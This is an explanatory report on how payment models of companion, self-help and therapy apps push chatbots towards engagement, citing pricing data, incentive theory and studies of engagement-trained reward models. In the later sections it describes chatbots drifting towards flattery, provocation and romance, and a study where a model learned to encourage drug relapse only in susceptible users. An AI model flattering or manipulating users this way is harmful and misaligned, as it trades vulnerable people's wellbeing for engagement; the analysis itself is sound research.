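# Revenue models of emotional support apps and the behavior they reward

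## What these apps sell and who pays

People use emotional support apps for company, comfort or mental health care. They may talk to an artificial character, a self-help chatbot or a human therapist. They find the apps in phone app stores or on the web, or get them through an employer, insurer or doctor. The apps get their money from users, advertisers, employers, insurers and public health systems.

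The billable event, meaning whatever triggers a payment, varies by payer. It can be a month of access, a therapy session, an ad shown on the screen, an employee covered by the plan, or a fall in a symptom score. A company paid by the month does best when people stay subscribed, while one paid per covered employee collects the same fee for someone who never opens the app. It is unclear whether these differences change the replies a lonely or depressed person gets.

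### Five kinds of product

A companion app offers a lasting relationship with an artificial character, who may be a friend, a partner or a figure from fiction. Replika, a typical example, is free to download, and its maker, Luka, sells subscriptions and "gems", an in-app currency. On March 30, 2026, App Pricing Lab, which tracks App Store prices, recorded monthly plans at $7.99 and $14.99, yearly plans at $49.99 and $69.99, and packs of gems from $0.99 to $19.99. Character.AI, where users talk to characters that other users have created, charges $9.99 a month, according to Sacra's *Character.AI*, a profile for investors. Character.AI is now in bankruptcy. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that it spent $56.1 million on computing from January through August, against monthly revenue of a little over $5.3 million. The platform will probably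 survive, since *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026), published on December 2, named a buyer that plans to keep it running. A court hearing on the sale is due on December 7 and 8.

Self-help wellness chatbots offer coping exercises and a conversation about a bad day, and their makers market them as wellness rather than treatment. One such chatbot, Wysa, is sold both to individuals and to organizations. The App Store's *Wysa* listing gave individual subscription prices in April 2024 of $99.99 a year for the self-help tools and $99.99 a month with a human coach added. Insurers and employers can also buy Wysa for their members and staff, and the company counts 11 million "lives covered" this way. Members of one insurance scheme get a Lite version, and Wysa tells those who want the Premium one to ask their insurer to include it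 or buy it themselves. Ash, a newer chatbot from Slingshot AI, is free to download, with in-app purchases from $19.99 to $329.99 in August 2026, as listed in App Pricing Lab's *Ash*. Products in this group can disappear quickly. Earkick, which had more than 250,000 users, disappeared from the App Store while Common Sense Media (2026) was testing it and four other AI mental health apps with a Stanford laboratory.

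Therapy platforms sell human therapists' time. A BetterHelp subscription normally costs $70 to $100 a week and covers one live session by video, phone or chat, group sessions, worksheets, and messages to the therapist between sessions. Clients pay for the week even if they miss the live session, and may owe another $15 if they cancel it less than 24 hours ahead. For clients whose insurance covers their therapist, billing is by the session instead, though the same therapists can see both groups. Many insured clients pay $15 or less per session, and some pay nothing.

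Some companies now sell both human therapy and AI chatbots. Talkspace built its business on contracts with insurers and employers, who cover or subsidize therapy with a human. It now also offers an AI guide called Tee, which is free for the first week and $19.99 a month after that. Talkspace's chief executive, Jon Cohen, told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the company was still working out how to price it. Cohen hopes to sell Tee to employers, but it is unclear whether insurers will pay for an AI guide.

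A digital therapeutic is software that a regulator has authorized to treat a medical condition. A clinician prescribes it, and an insurer or public program may pay for it much as it would for a drug. The US Food and Drug Administration approved reSET, an online program for substance use disorder. Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, then covered it in Florida and Massachusetts. Its maker, Pear Therapeutics, still went bankrupt, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences recounts in *AI and Mental Health Care*. Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for older people, now has billing codes for this kind of software, but the Academy is unsure how quickly doctors and insurers will adopt them.

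The last group is general assistants such as ChatGPT. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a tool for almost anything, and some people use it or its rivals for support. In a survey of Italians aged 11 to 25 cited by Tremolada in *There is not only ChatGpt, how much is the companion app market*, 15 percent said they ask AI for personal advice. Sensor Tower (2026), a firm that estimates app use and revenue, put the ChatGPT mobile app at one billion monthly users in May 2026. If one in a hundred turned to it for comfort, that would be ten million people a month. Subscribers and advertisers both pay for ChatGPT. A user profiled in Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) spends $40 a month on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini together, or about $20 each if the two cost the same. 吳 (2026) reports in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* that ChatGPT's share of US digital ad spending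 rose from under 0.2 percent to nearly 0.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

### What employers and health services pay for

Prices for individuals are easy to look up, but contracts with employers and health services usually aren't. Suppliers to the British public sector do publish price lists, and three of these show how much suppliers can differ in what they bill for.

Thrive sells a mental health app to employers for £26.64 a year per member of staff (Thrive, 2026). Under this per-member contract, the employer pays a fixed fee for each person covered, even if they never use the app. An employer with 1,000 staff pays £26,640 whether 400 of them open it or 20 do. Thrive presents this as an advantage because the buyer knows the cost in advance.

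Sword (2026) asks about ten times as much for Mind, its AI wellbeing program: £300 to £500 per unit for orders below 1,000 units and £200 to £300 above that. A unit seems to cover one participant rather than one employee on the payroll, which would explain much of the difference.

Limbic makes a chatbot that handles referrals to mental health services, and it charges per referral (Limbic, 2025). The price starts at £5.49 and falls to £3.50 for volumes above 30,000, with a minimum contract of £35,000 a year. The fee includes unlimited interactions with the bot, so longer conversations bring Limbic no extra money and presumably add a little to its computing costs.

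| Product | Example | Who pays | Billable event | Typical price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Replika | User | A month or year of access; a pack of gems | $7.99 or $14.99 a month | App Pricing Lab |
| Self-help chatbot, sold to individuals | Ash | User | An in-app purchase | $19.99 to $329.99 | App Pricing Lab |
| Self-help app, sold to employers | Thrive | Employer | A person covered for a year | £26.64 | Thrive |
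| Therapy platform | BetterHelp | User, or insurer and user together | A week of access; with insurance, a session | $70 to $100 a week; for many insured clients, $15 or less a session | BetterHelp |
| Digital therapeutic | reSET | Insurer or public program | A prescription | No standard price; it depends on the insurer | American Academy of Arts and Sciences |
| General assistant | ChatGPT | User; advertiser | A month of access; an ad | About $20 a month | Michigan Public |

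The prices in the table aren't directly comparable. Thrive's £26.64 a year is an average across a whole workforce, including employees who don't use the app, while Replika's price is what an individual chooses to pay. If a tenth of a workforce used Thrive, the employer would be paying about £266 a year for each user.

### The numbers companies watch

Between payments, companies track engagement, retention and churn. Engagement is how much people use an app, measured in messages, minutes or days active. Retention is the share of users who still use the app, or still pay for it, after a given time. If 1,000 people install an app on March 1 and 250 of them are using it on March 31, its 30-day retention is 25 percent. Churn is the share of paying users who cancel in a given period. If an app has 10,000 subscribers on May 1 and 800 of them cancel by May 31, its monthly churn is 8 percent.

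These measures don't always change together. A person who buys a yearly plan in January and forgets the app by February has almost no engagement, but doesn't count towards churn until they cancel, and the company has the whole year's money whether or not they do.

A company can find out what affects such numbers by running an A/B test, in which it gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Half the users might get a chatbot that ends every reply with a question, and half a chatbot that doesn't. If the first group is still more active a month later, the questions are probably the reason, because the company assigned users to the groups at random.

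A reward model is a second model that developers train to score the chatbot's replies, then use to train the chatbot towards replies that score well. Suppose a user writes that all her friends secretly dislike her, and the people who rate sample replies mostly prefer the one that agrees with her. A reward model trained on those ratings will score agreement highly, and the chatbot will be pushed towards agreeing. The result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests.

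Health services and insurers often care about symptoms, which they mostly measure with two short questionnaires. In both, people rate how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". The PHQ-9 has nine questions about depression, for a total of 0 to 27, and the GAD-7 has seven about anxiety, for a total of 0 to 21. Outcome-based pricing ties some or all of the payment to measured improvement. For instance, an insurer might hold back part of the fee until a member's PHQ-9 score has dropped by five points.

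### How big the companion market is

Of the five groups, companion apps have the clearest public revenue figures, because most sell through the app stores and research firms estimate what apps earn there. Sensor Tower's *State of AI Apps 2026* (Ma, 2026) reports that companion apps took in $150 million on mobile in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the first quarter of 2023. Revenue grew faster than the number of users, so the average user is paying more. Companion apps still earn much less than general assistants. They made about 8 percent of the $1.9 billion that all generative AI apps took in on mobile that quarter, and ChatGPT alone has made nearly $1.3 billion in a single quarter.

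DigitalToday, also working from Sensor Tower data, reports growth of about 30 percent over the previous quarter, the fastest of any type of generative AI app. The three biggest earners were PolyBuzz, Chai and the Korean app Zeta, ahead of Replika and Character.AI.

Ma describes the market as fragmented, with revenue spread over many new companies and no settled leader. Older figures seem to show a more concentrated market. Tremolada reports that Appfigures, a competitor of Sensor Tower, found in 2025 that the top 10 percent of companion apps took 89 percent of the revenue. Tremolada adds that 33 apps, or about 10 percent, had passed $1 million in lifetime spending, which implies about 330 apps in total. The two accounts are compatible, because a few dozen top apps can compete hard with each other while the other 300 earn very little.

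The other 2025 estimates are dated and somewhat doubtful. Appfigures put revenue at $82 million for the first half of 2025 and expected more than $120 million for the full year. That leaves only about $38 million for the second half, which is odd for a category growing by 64 percent a year. Tremolada also gives $221 million in consumer spending "since the beginning of the year", which can't be right if revenue was $82 million for six months. The larger figure looks like the apps' lifetime total.

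The two firms' figures also can't be combined into one series. If Sensor Tower's $150 million was a 30 percent rise, the last quarter of 2025 brought in about $115 million, nearly as much as the $120 million Appfigures expected for the whole year. Part of the gap is that the forecast was too low, and part may be fees. Appfigures notes in *AI Apps Break Revenue Records (And It's Not Just ChatGPT)* (2025) that it normally reports net revenue, which is what developers keep after Apple and Google take their cut. But fees can't explain the whole gap. Even with a 30 percent cut, $120 million net is only about $171 million gross, while the first half ($82 million) and the last quarter ($115 million) already add up to $197 million. The most likely remaining explanation is that the two firms count different sets of apps.

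In *How Big is Character AI, the Companion App That's Getting Sued* (2024), Appfigures estimated that the app grossed $400,000 in September 2024. It divided that figure by $9.99, the monthly price of the app's only subscription, to estimate that the app had a little over 40,000 paying users. This estimate doesn't include anyone who paid on Character.AI's website.

That gap affects the whole category. Sensor Tower's estimates cover in-app revenue from Apple's App Store and Google Play. As *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* notes, they exclude advertising revenue and other app stores, so they largely miss China. They also exclude web payments, which may be becoming more important. Zeta's web-only users rose 87 percent in a year, slightly faster than its app-only users, and the number who use both rose 157 percent. Companies also have a reason to send people to their websites to pay, because they can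 avoid the store's fee there. The $150 million estimate is therefore probably lower than what people spend on companion apps, though it could be higher than what the companies keep if it includes store fees.

Appfigures counts an app as a companion if users talk to ready-made or user-made characters that are meant to have a real personality. This excludes ChatGPT, no matter how many people confide in it. Grok, the general assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, is harder to classify because it added animated companion characters in July 2025, and it's impossible to tell from a subscriber's payment which part of the app they came for. The definition would presumably exclude Wysa and Ash too, and an employer's contract with Thrive never passes through an app store.

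## The argument that payment shapes what a chatbot says

Suppose a companion app charges $10 a month, and its maker notices that people who send more than 20 messages a day rarely cancel. The company tests two versions of the chatbot and keeps the one that gets more messages. If that version gets them by sounding hurt whenever the user wants to go to bed, the subscription has changed what the chatbot says, even though nobody at the company asked for that behavior.

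The argument behind this example has four premises:

1. A company's income depends on a billable event, such as a renewed subscription.
2. The company tracks a measure that predicts this event, such as messages per day.
3. The company uses the measure to train the chatbot, write its instructions or choose between versions of it.
4. Some behavior that raises the measure is bad for the user.

All four conditions have to be true of the same product. A company that counts messages every hour but keeps the count from the people who train the chatbot meets only the first two. Even when all four are true, they show only that there is pressure towards harmful behavior, which a company may resist.

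### Paying for measurable work

Long before there were chatbots, economists explained why such a push might exist. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employers so often pay a flat wage when they could measure part of the work and reward it. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to drill what the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some teachers may also cheat. In 1989, a South Carolina school caught a teacher passing test answers to students to improve her own performance rating.

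The core of the model is short. Let m be the effort a worker puts into the task the employer can measure, and u the effort put into the one the employer can't. Leaving out measurement error, the employer pays

w = αm + β

where β is a fixed wage and α is the bonus for each unit of measured work. Suppose that an hour of either task is equally tiring. An extra hour on the measured task earns α, and an extra hour on the other earns nothing, so with any bonus above zero the worker puts everything into m. If the job is worthless without some u, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder renovating a house, where the owner can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure care or good advice. The proof assumes that the builder likes the work enough to do some of it without a bonus. A flat fee paid to someone who doesn't care about the job buys very little.

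Usually the two tasks compete less completely than this. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula, when the employer measures m exactly, comes down to

α = (value of m) − d × (value of u)

where d is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If a unit of m is worth 1, a unit of u is worth 2 and d is 0.5, the right bonus is zero, even though the measured work is valuable and easy to count. If the tasks help each other, d is negative and the employer should pay a larger bonus. So everything depends on d, and for emotional support apps it could have either sign. A chatbot that remembers the name of a user's sister is probably both more comforting and harder to leave. One that discourages the user from phoning her keeps the conversation going at the sister's expense.

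A chatbot doesn't get tired, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's model applies more directly to the people who build it. A team with 10 engineers and a retention target will spend little time on whether users sleep better. The model's remedy is to give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another with weaker incentives. An app company could similarly separate its growth team from its clinical team, but both would still be editing the same replies.

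### Why a longer conversation can be a worse one

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) find that a company that only wants its users to be happy can still misjudge what they want by watching what they do. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

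Their model is about someone scrolling through posts or videos, but it carries over fairly well to messages. The user has a considered view of when to stop, and also an impulse to have just one more. After each message there is a probability q that the user, on reflection, still wants to go on. There is also a probability p that impulse keeps the user there regardless, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". A message the user really wants is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W spent elsewhere. The expected length of a conversation, T, and its net benefit to the user, S, are then

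T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the part of the conversation the user wants, and the second covers the part after that, when each message has no benefit and leaves the user worse off by W. Raising p increases T and decreases S, and the company can see only T.

Here is an example with v = 1.5, W = 1 and, except in the last row, q = 0.9:

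| Chatbot | p | Messages per conversation (T) | Benefit to the user (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Some pull | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Strong pull | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| The most pull the user will accept | 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| More than that | 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| No pull, better conversation (q = 0.93) | 0 | about 14 | about 7 |

A company that measures only conversation length can't tell a strong pull to keep talking from a better conversation, even with an A/B test. Both lead to about 14 messages, but the user gains about seven times as much from the better conversation. If the company keeps increasing the pull, its numbers will improve steadily until the user abruptly leaves for good.

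Pull can help the user in this model. Suppose that more gripping messages are also more enjoyable, so that v rises by 0.4 × p. The user is then best off with a p of 0.5, where the benefit is 6 rather than 5. But a company maximizing length will raise p to about 0.9, where conversations run to almost 19 messages and the benefit is back to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model treats each item as independent of the last, while a chatbot's reply depends on everything the user has said. It also leaves out how past use can change what a person needs later, which is a large part of addiction. Both simplifications probably make the model too optimistic about a companion app that someone uses every night for a year.

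The model supports the argument's premise that a measure can rise while users do worse. But it also complicates the argument, because a charity that judged its chatbot by conversation length would make the same mistake. Payment is therefore to blame only if it affects which measure a company picks or how hard the company pursues it.

### BetterHelp's pay by the word

BetterHelp's human therapists are a useful precedent, because the company paid them partly by the word. According to a former BetterHelp therapist writing for Choosing Therapy, the company converts messages into minutes:

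minutes = (client's words)/60 + 2 × (therapist's words)/60

BetterHelp adds the minutes it credits for messages to the time a therapist spends in live sessions. It then pays $30 an hour for the first five hours of the week, $35 for the next five, and so on up to $70 for hours beyond 35. If a client writes 300 words and the therapist answers with 300, that counts as 15 minutes, or $7.50 at the lowest rate. Therapists earn money more easily from the client's words than from their own, because most people can read 60 words in about 15 seconds and BetterHelp credits a full minute for it.

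Therapists are paid for at most 60 minutes of messaging a week, though Choosing Therapy doesn't make clear whether this limit applies to each client or to a therapist's whole caseload. If client and therapist write the same amount, they reach the limit after 1,200 words each, and the therapist earns nothing for further words.

The formula was in use by about mid-2022, when KFF Health News received a compensation sheet showing the same hourly rates and pay for words both read and written (*Digital Mental Health Companies Draw Scrutiny and Growing Concerns*). A therapist's blog post, *BetterHelp*, describes extra pay for reading and writing messages as of January 2024. It is unclear when the practice began or whether it continues in 2026. BetterHelp defends the general approach in its *Frequently asked questions*, calling a model "based on engagement" the best way to pay therapists. It explains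 that therapists who see more clients earn more, but doesn't mention pay for words.

Clients pay BetterHelp by the week, so extra words bring in no extra money. BetterHelp presumably pays therapists for them because clients who hear from their therapist are more likely to stay subscribed. An anonymous therapist quoted by SideHusl, a site that reviews freelance work, describes monthly bonuses that reward retention more directly, from $200 for five clients to $2,500 for 50, if the therapist kept them for at least three months. The therapist advised writing to every client at least every three days.

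Therapists disagree about how being paid for messages affected therapy on BetterHelp. Bradley Boivin, a psychologist who worked for the company for three months, told KFF Health News that colleagues felt pressured to answer at all hours. BetterHelp's founder, Alon Matas, replied that the company doesn't expect immediate answers. In September 2022, the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) published interviews with two members who had worked for the platform. Janine Hayter got messages from clients who had just argued with a boyfriend and wanted to know what to do, and she worried that instant answers would make them dependent. Katie Rose answered during her normal working hours and considered the pay for messages a fair incentive to respond.

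There is better evidence that therapists adapted their writing to the pay formula. Online reviews summarized by Choosing Therapy include complaints that BetterHelp stopped paying for copied and pasted text, which suggests that pasting was common enough to concern the company. A contractor on Glassdoor, a site where workers review employers, says that BetterHelp has dropped therapists for pasting and that word counts have to be "balanced" in some way the company won't explain. Such a rule might explain an odd complaint on the Toxic Cooking Show, a podcast by two former BetterHelp therapists, that the system penalized thorough replies. If BetterHelp doesn't pay in full for long answers to short messages, therapists can earn more by getting clients to write more.

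Worksheets are another example. In Mad in America's *Get help, you deserve to be happy!*, a psychologist who tried the service as a client describes a therapist who sent a worksheet to fill out alone instead of working through the psychologist's thoughts in the session. The psychologist later learned that therapists earned more when clients completed worksheets. The extra pay may have influenced the therapist's choice, but therapists who earn nothing extra for worksheets hand them out too.

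It is doubtful that pay by the word mattered much. The blog post calls the extra pay "minuscule", and a Glassdoor reviewer puts it at "literally cents", which is right for short messages, since a two-word reply earns about three cents at the lowest rate. Word counts could matter more to therapists close to the threshold for a benefit. BetterHelp paid a $650 monthly health insurance stipend only to those who kept up 30 hours a week, and one counselor told Mad in America that this became harder to reach once the company stopped counting words that clients wrote on worksheets. She also said therapists had to text clients every three days and answer within 24 hours on weekdays, or risk losing new referrals. Those rules were separate from pay by the word and could alone explain much of the pressure to keep writing.

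BetterHelp is probably the only organization that could settle the question. It could check whether therapists assigned fewer worksheets after it stopped counting the words, and whether their clients did better or worse.

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. They explain that independent contractors own what they build, so they bear the loss if they neglect it. BetterHelp's therapists are contractors, but according to the Glassdoor reviewer, they break their contract if they steer clients to their own practice. They therefore have a freelancer's incentive to produce words but no comparable stake in the client relationship.

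The comparison between therapists and chatbots is limited in two ways. Therapists have professional ethics and can lose their licenses, and they can refuse to go along, as Boivin did when he told his clients he wouldn't do therapy by text. If a company trains a chatbot on a bad measure, nobody in the conversation can refuse. On the other hand, a chatbot doesn't need an income, so pay can affect it only through decisions people at the company make.

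### Where the argument could fail

Income depends on the billable event almost by definition, but that event may have little to do with the conversation. At a flat monthly price, a subscriber who talks all night pays the same as one who says little, and costs more to serve. Computing costs can be large enough to matter; at one point Character.AI was spending more on computing than it earned. A company in that position might prefer customers who renew but talk little. Its accounts could show whether those customers are more profitable if they broke down revenue and computing costs by how much each subscriber talks.

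The number of messages users send may be a poor guide to whether they renew. People who like an app send more messages and renew more often, but it doesn't follow that getting them to send 10 more messages makes them renew. A company could check this by looking at A/B tests in which one version got more messages and seeing whether more of that version's users were still paying three months later. If they weren't, increasing messages wouldn't raise subscription revenue, though a company might still do it to impress investors.

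Raters' liking for agreement can make a chatbot sycophantic even if the raters are volunteers and no revenue is involved. This is the strongest objection to the idea that business measures get into training. Sycophancy is therefore weak evidence of a profit motive, even in a well-known case like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for being too flattering. Training records would be the most direct evidence, but an experiment could also help. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one on ratings alone and one on ratings plus retention, and count how often each agrees with a user who is plainly wrong. If both do so equally often, adding retention did not make the model more sycophantic. I still expect payment to matter later, when a company has discovered the flattery and has to decide whether to remove something its customers like.

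Market discipline is the most general objection to the premise that what raises the measure can hurt the user. Unhappy users cancel, and a company that harms people risks lawsuits and bad press. The incentive to keep users happy can be large. At $10 a month, a user who stays for two years pays $240, compared with $20 from one who leaves after two months.

Cancellation protects users less than this suggests. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users leave only when the benefit falls below zero, so a company can cut a user's benefit from 5 to almost nothing without losing the subscription. Competition helps somewhat. If a better alternative raises W from 1 to 1.2 in the example above, the user will put up with only 2.5 unwanted messages per conversation instead of 5. But the model assumes that users correctly judge what they get from the app. A lonely user who believes that only the chatbot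 understands them may keep paying while it leaves them worse off.

Bad press can change what a company does. Mad in America reports that BetterHelp cut its ties with Caredash in August 2022 after an outcry from mental health professionals. Caredash had listed thousands of therapists without permission and steered people looking for them to BetterHelp. Those therapists could see their own names on the site, but outsiders rarely see what a chatbot says in private. And if a user gradually stops calling friends over two years, it is hard to prove that the chatbot was the reason. Lawsuits and press coverage are therefore likely to restrain companies more from sudden, documented harms than from slow ones.

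Companies could test the objection by combining cancellation records with regular questions about how users are doing. If users who are getting lonelier cancel sooner than others, companies have some financial incentive to prevent loneliness. If they stay longer, companies earn more from people who are getting lonelier. To learn whether the chatbot is causing the loneliness, a company would have to randomly assign users to different versions and track their wellbeing as well as their messages.

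## How a business measure becomes a training target

A business measure, such as the number of messages users send, affects what a chatbot says only when the company uses it to shape the chatbot. There are four main ways to do this. The company can train a reward model on what users did, such as whether they wrote back, and favor replies that the model scores highly. It can use users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up, as rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly rated replies more likely. It can run an A/B test and release the version that does better on the measure. Its staff can also write the chatbot's instructions, or a persona for it to play, with the measure in mind.

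Companies have published good evidence of the first three. Written instructions are the cheapest to change and the hardest for outsiders to study.

### Chai's reward for keeping users writing

The clearest case comes from Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They wanted users to keep coming back, but a retention test takes a month, so they also needed something they could measure within hours. They chose mean conversation length:

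MCL = (|C₁| + |C₂| + … + |Cₙ|)/n

Here |C| is the number of messages the user sends in one conversation, and n is the number of conversations. Three conversations of 4, 10 and 16 messages have an MCL of 10.

A few very long conversations can distort this average. On October 25, 2022, half of the conversations on Chai had ten messages or fewer, but about one in a thousand had more than 5,000. Irvine and colleagues therefore averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. As a result, if a new version stretches a conversation from 90 messages to 300, that conversation drops out of the average and the version looks worse. The measure rewards turning short chats into medium ones and leaves out the very long sessions, which are the most worrying.

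The next step was to label past replies as good or bad without paying anyone to read them. A reply counted as good if the user sent at least K more messages after it:

yᵢ = 1 if N − i ≥ K, and 0 otherwise

where N is the number of turns in the conversation and i is the reply's position. (Irvine and colleagues print ranges that overlap by one reply, but their explanation in words gives this rule.)

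Suppose a user tells the chatbot about a fight with her sister. After the fourth reply she puts her phone down, and the labels come out like this:

| Chatbot's reply | User messages after it | Label if K = 1 | Label if K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks what happened | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Agrees that the sister was unfair | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Asks if the sister has always been jealous | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Suggests calling the sister tonight | 0 | 0 | 0 |

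Even the most useful reply gets a 0 if it leads the user to leave and call her sister. It gets the same label if she leaves because she is bored or her bus has arrived. Over millions of conversations, chance interruptions like the bus average out, since they follow good and bad replies alike. But advice that regularly leads people to go and talk to someone else will collect more 0s, so a reward model trained on these labels will score it low.

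Chai's reward model was a small language model that read the recent conversation and a possible reply, and estimated the probability that the label would be 1. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. This technique, called best-of-N selection, leaves the chatbot unchanged, so a company can add it to almost any model. Chai stayed with four replies. Choosing from 16 made conversations about 14 percent longer than choosing from four, but it took four times as much computing, and one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3 percent.

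Irvine and colleagues tested the system against the same chatbot without a reward model. Promising versions went through a 30-day test on groups of at least 10,000 new users. The abstract reports conversations up to 70 percent longer and an increase in retention of more than 30 percent, but the two figures don't describe the same version. The 30-day comparison of three reward models is more informative:

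| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| Keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 100 of every 1,000 users would have stayed without a reward model, about 130 stayed with the best one.

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The gap between 12.1 and 24.7 percent is about twice the combined margin of error, so it is probably real, but the gap between 24.7 and 30.3 percent could easily be due to chance. In the star-rating results, rewarding replies likely to get at least three stars out of four made conversations 9.8 percent longer, while rewarding only those likely to get four stars had almost no effect. Together with the retention results, this suggests that Chai gained more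 by avoiding replies users disliked than by finding the ones they liked most.

This weakens the simplest version of the argument about payment, in which a subscription company wants the longest possible conversations. It doesn't refute that argument, because Chai limited free users to 70 messages a day. A chatbot that keeps people writing brings more of them to that limit, where they can pay to continue. Irvine and colleagues give no figures on payments, so it is unclear which effect earned more. Their paper is also unfinished, with "X%" in place of some results.

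### Which replies get an answer

Irvine and colleagues don't describe how the winning replies differed from the losing ones. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using conversations from BlenderBot, a research chatbot that Meta had put online. Under one of their labels, which was the same as Chai's with K = 1, a reply was good if the user wrote anything afterwards. They had the chatbot write 20 replies at a time and picked the one with the best score. Crowdworkers compared the picks with BlenderBot's ordinary replies, and a language model checked them for unwanted traits.

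Choosing chatbot replies that users were likely to answer raised the share of controversial replies from 17 to 24.5 percent and of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 percent. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking people into writing back. Crowdworkers liked these replies no better than the ordinary ones. Choosing replies likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words instead cut the controversial share to 8.5 percent, and crowdworkers preferred those replies.

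All these percentages are whole or half points, which suggests a sample of about 200 replies. With so few, the rise in controversy could just about be chance, though the halving probably isn't. Joy also has a drawback as a target. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot that avoids upsetting messages may also avoid serious subjects. That would be a bad trait in an app for people who are struggling.

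Romance may prompt another message more effectively than provocation does. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long in the logs it analyzed. Many of these users were exceptionally heavy users, and the romance may have resulted from their attachment rather than caused it. But if flirtatious replies come before long conversations in the training data, a reward model that predicts whether the user will keep writing will tend to score those replies highly, even if they don't cause the long conversations.

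### Meta's fifteen versions

Chai went further in *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which calls user engagement the "main objective function" and defines it as the average time each visiting user spends. Surprisingly, given the 2023 results, the researchers treat retention as a useful industry standard that may not match what they really want. They had three small models take turns at random within a conversation and used the 2023 reward model to choose each model's replies. In a 30-day A/B test, this mixture beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both engagement and retention, with about a twentieth of the computing.

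Other companion companies have revealed less. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), who work mostly at Meta, call the methods of Character.AI and Replika "opaque". Their report, *CharacterFlywheel*, describes how Meta built 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve engagement. They measured its "breadth", or how regularly users engaged during a test week, and its "depth", or how much users engaged if they did so at all.

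For each version, annotators rank pairs of replies by how engaging they are, and Meta trains a reward model on the rankings. Other reward models predict what users will do, including whether they will write back within ten minutes. Meta then generates several replies to real messages, keeps the best-scoring ones and trains the next version to imitate them. This changes the chatbot itself, whereas Chai only filtered its chatbot's replies. Next, Meta applies reinforcement learning, using the reward model based on annotators' rankings, and then runs a week-long A/B test.

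Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement, by as much as 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. The exception was version 12, which barely changed breadth and lowered depth by 2.9 percent. Yet on users' conversations, the reward model had scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too hard for an imperfect score, and they now try to keep a new version's win rate below 65 percent.

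Meta also decided against using predictions of user behavior directly in reinforcement learning. People often give a thumbs-up as they say goodbye, when compliments and good wishes are common, so a chatbot trained on those ratings drifts towards flattery. A reward model could also score well by recognizing the kind of conversation, such as romantic role-play, without evaluating the reply. Meta therefore used the predictions only to help choose training examples, so whether users wrote back still affected what the chatbot learned, but less directly.

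The main traits Nie and colleagues monitored include preachiness, emojis, needless refusals and positive sentiment. Positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 percent of replies. Meta also screened for unsafe content. None of these checks measures how users feel afterwards, so it is unclear whether the gains in depth came from better conversation or from a stronger pull to keep talking.

### Training on what users like

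Using ratings as rewards raises a different problem, because users differ in what they reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a second language model.

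In the "therapy-talk" setting, users described a temptation, such as going back to drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in. Background details in the conversation hinted at which kind of user was speaking, for example by implying that the user was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

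Suppose, as an invented example, that 2 percent of users are susceptible. Sound advice earns an average rating of 0.3 from them and 0.8 from everyone else, while encouragement earns 0.9 from them and 0.1 from everyone else. Giving everyone sound advice earns an overall average of 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790, and encouraging everyone earns 0.116. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest sound advice earns the most, 0.802. The gain is tiny, but training that maximizes ratings will push the model toward this behavior if the model can tell the users apart. A company watching the average would see a slight improvement.

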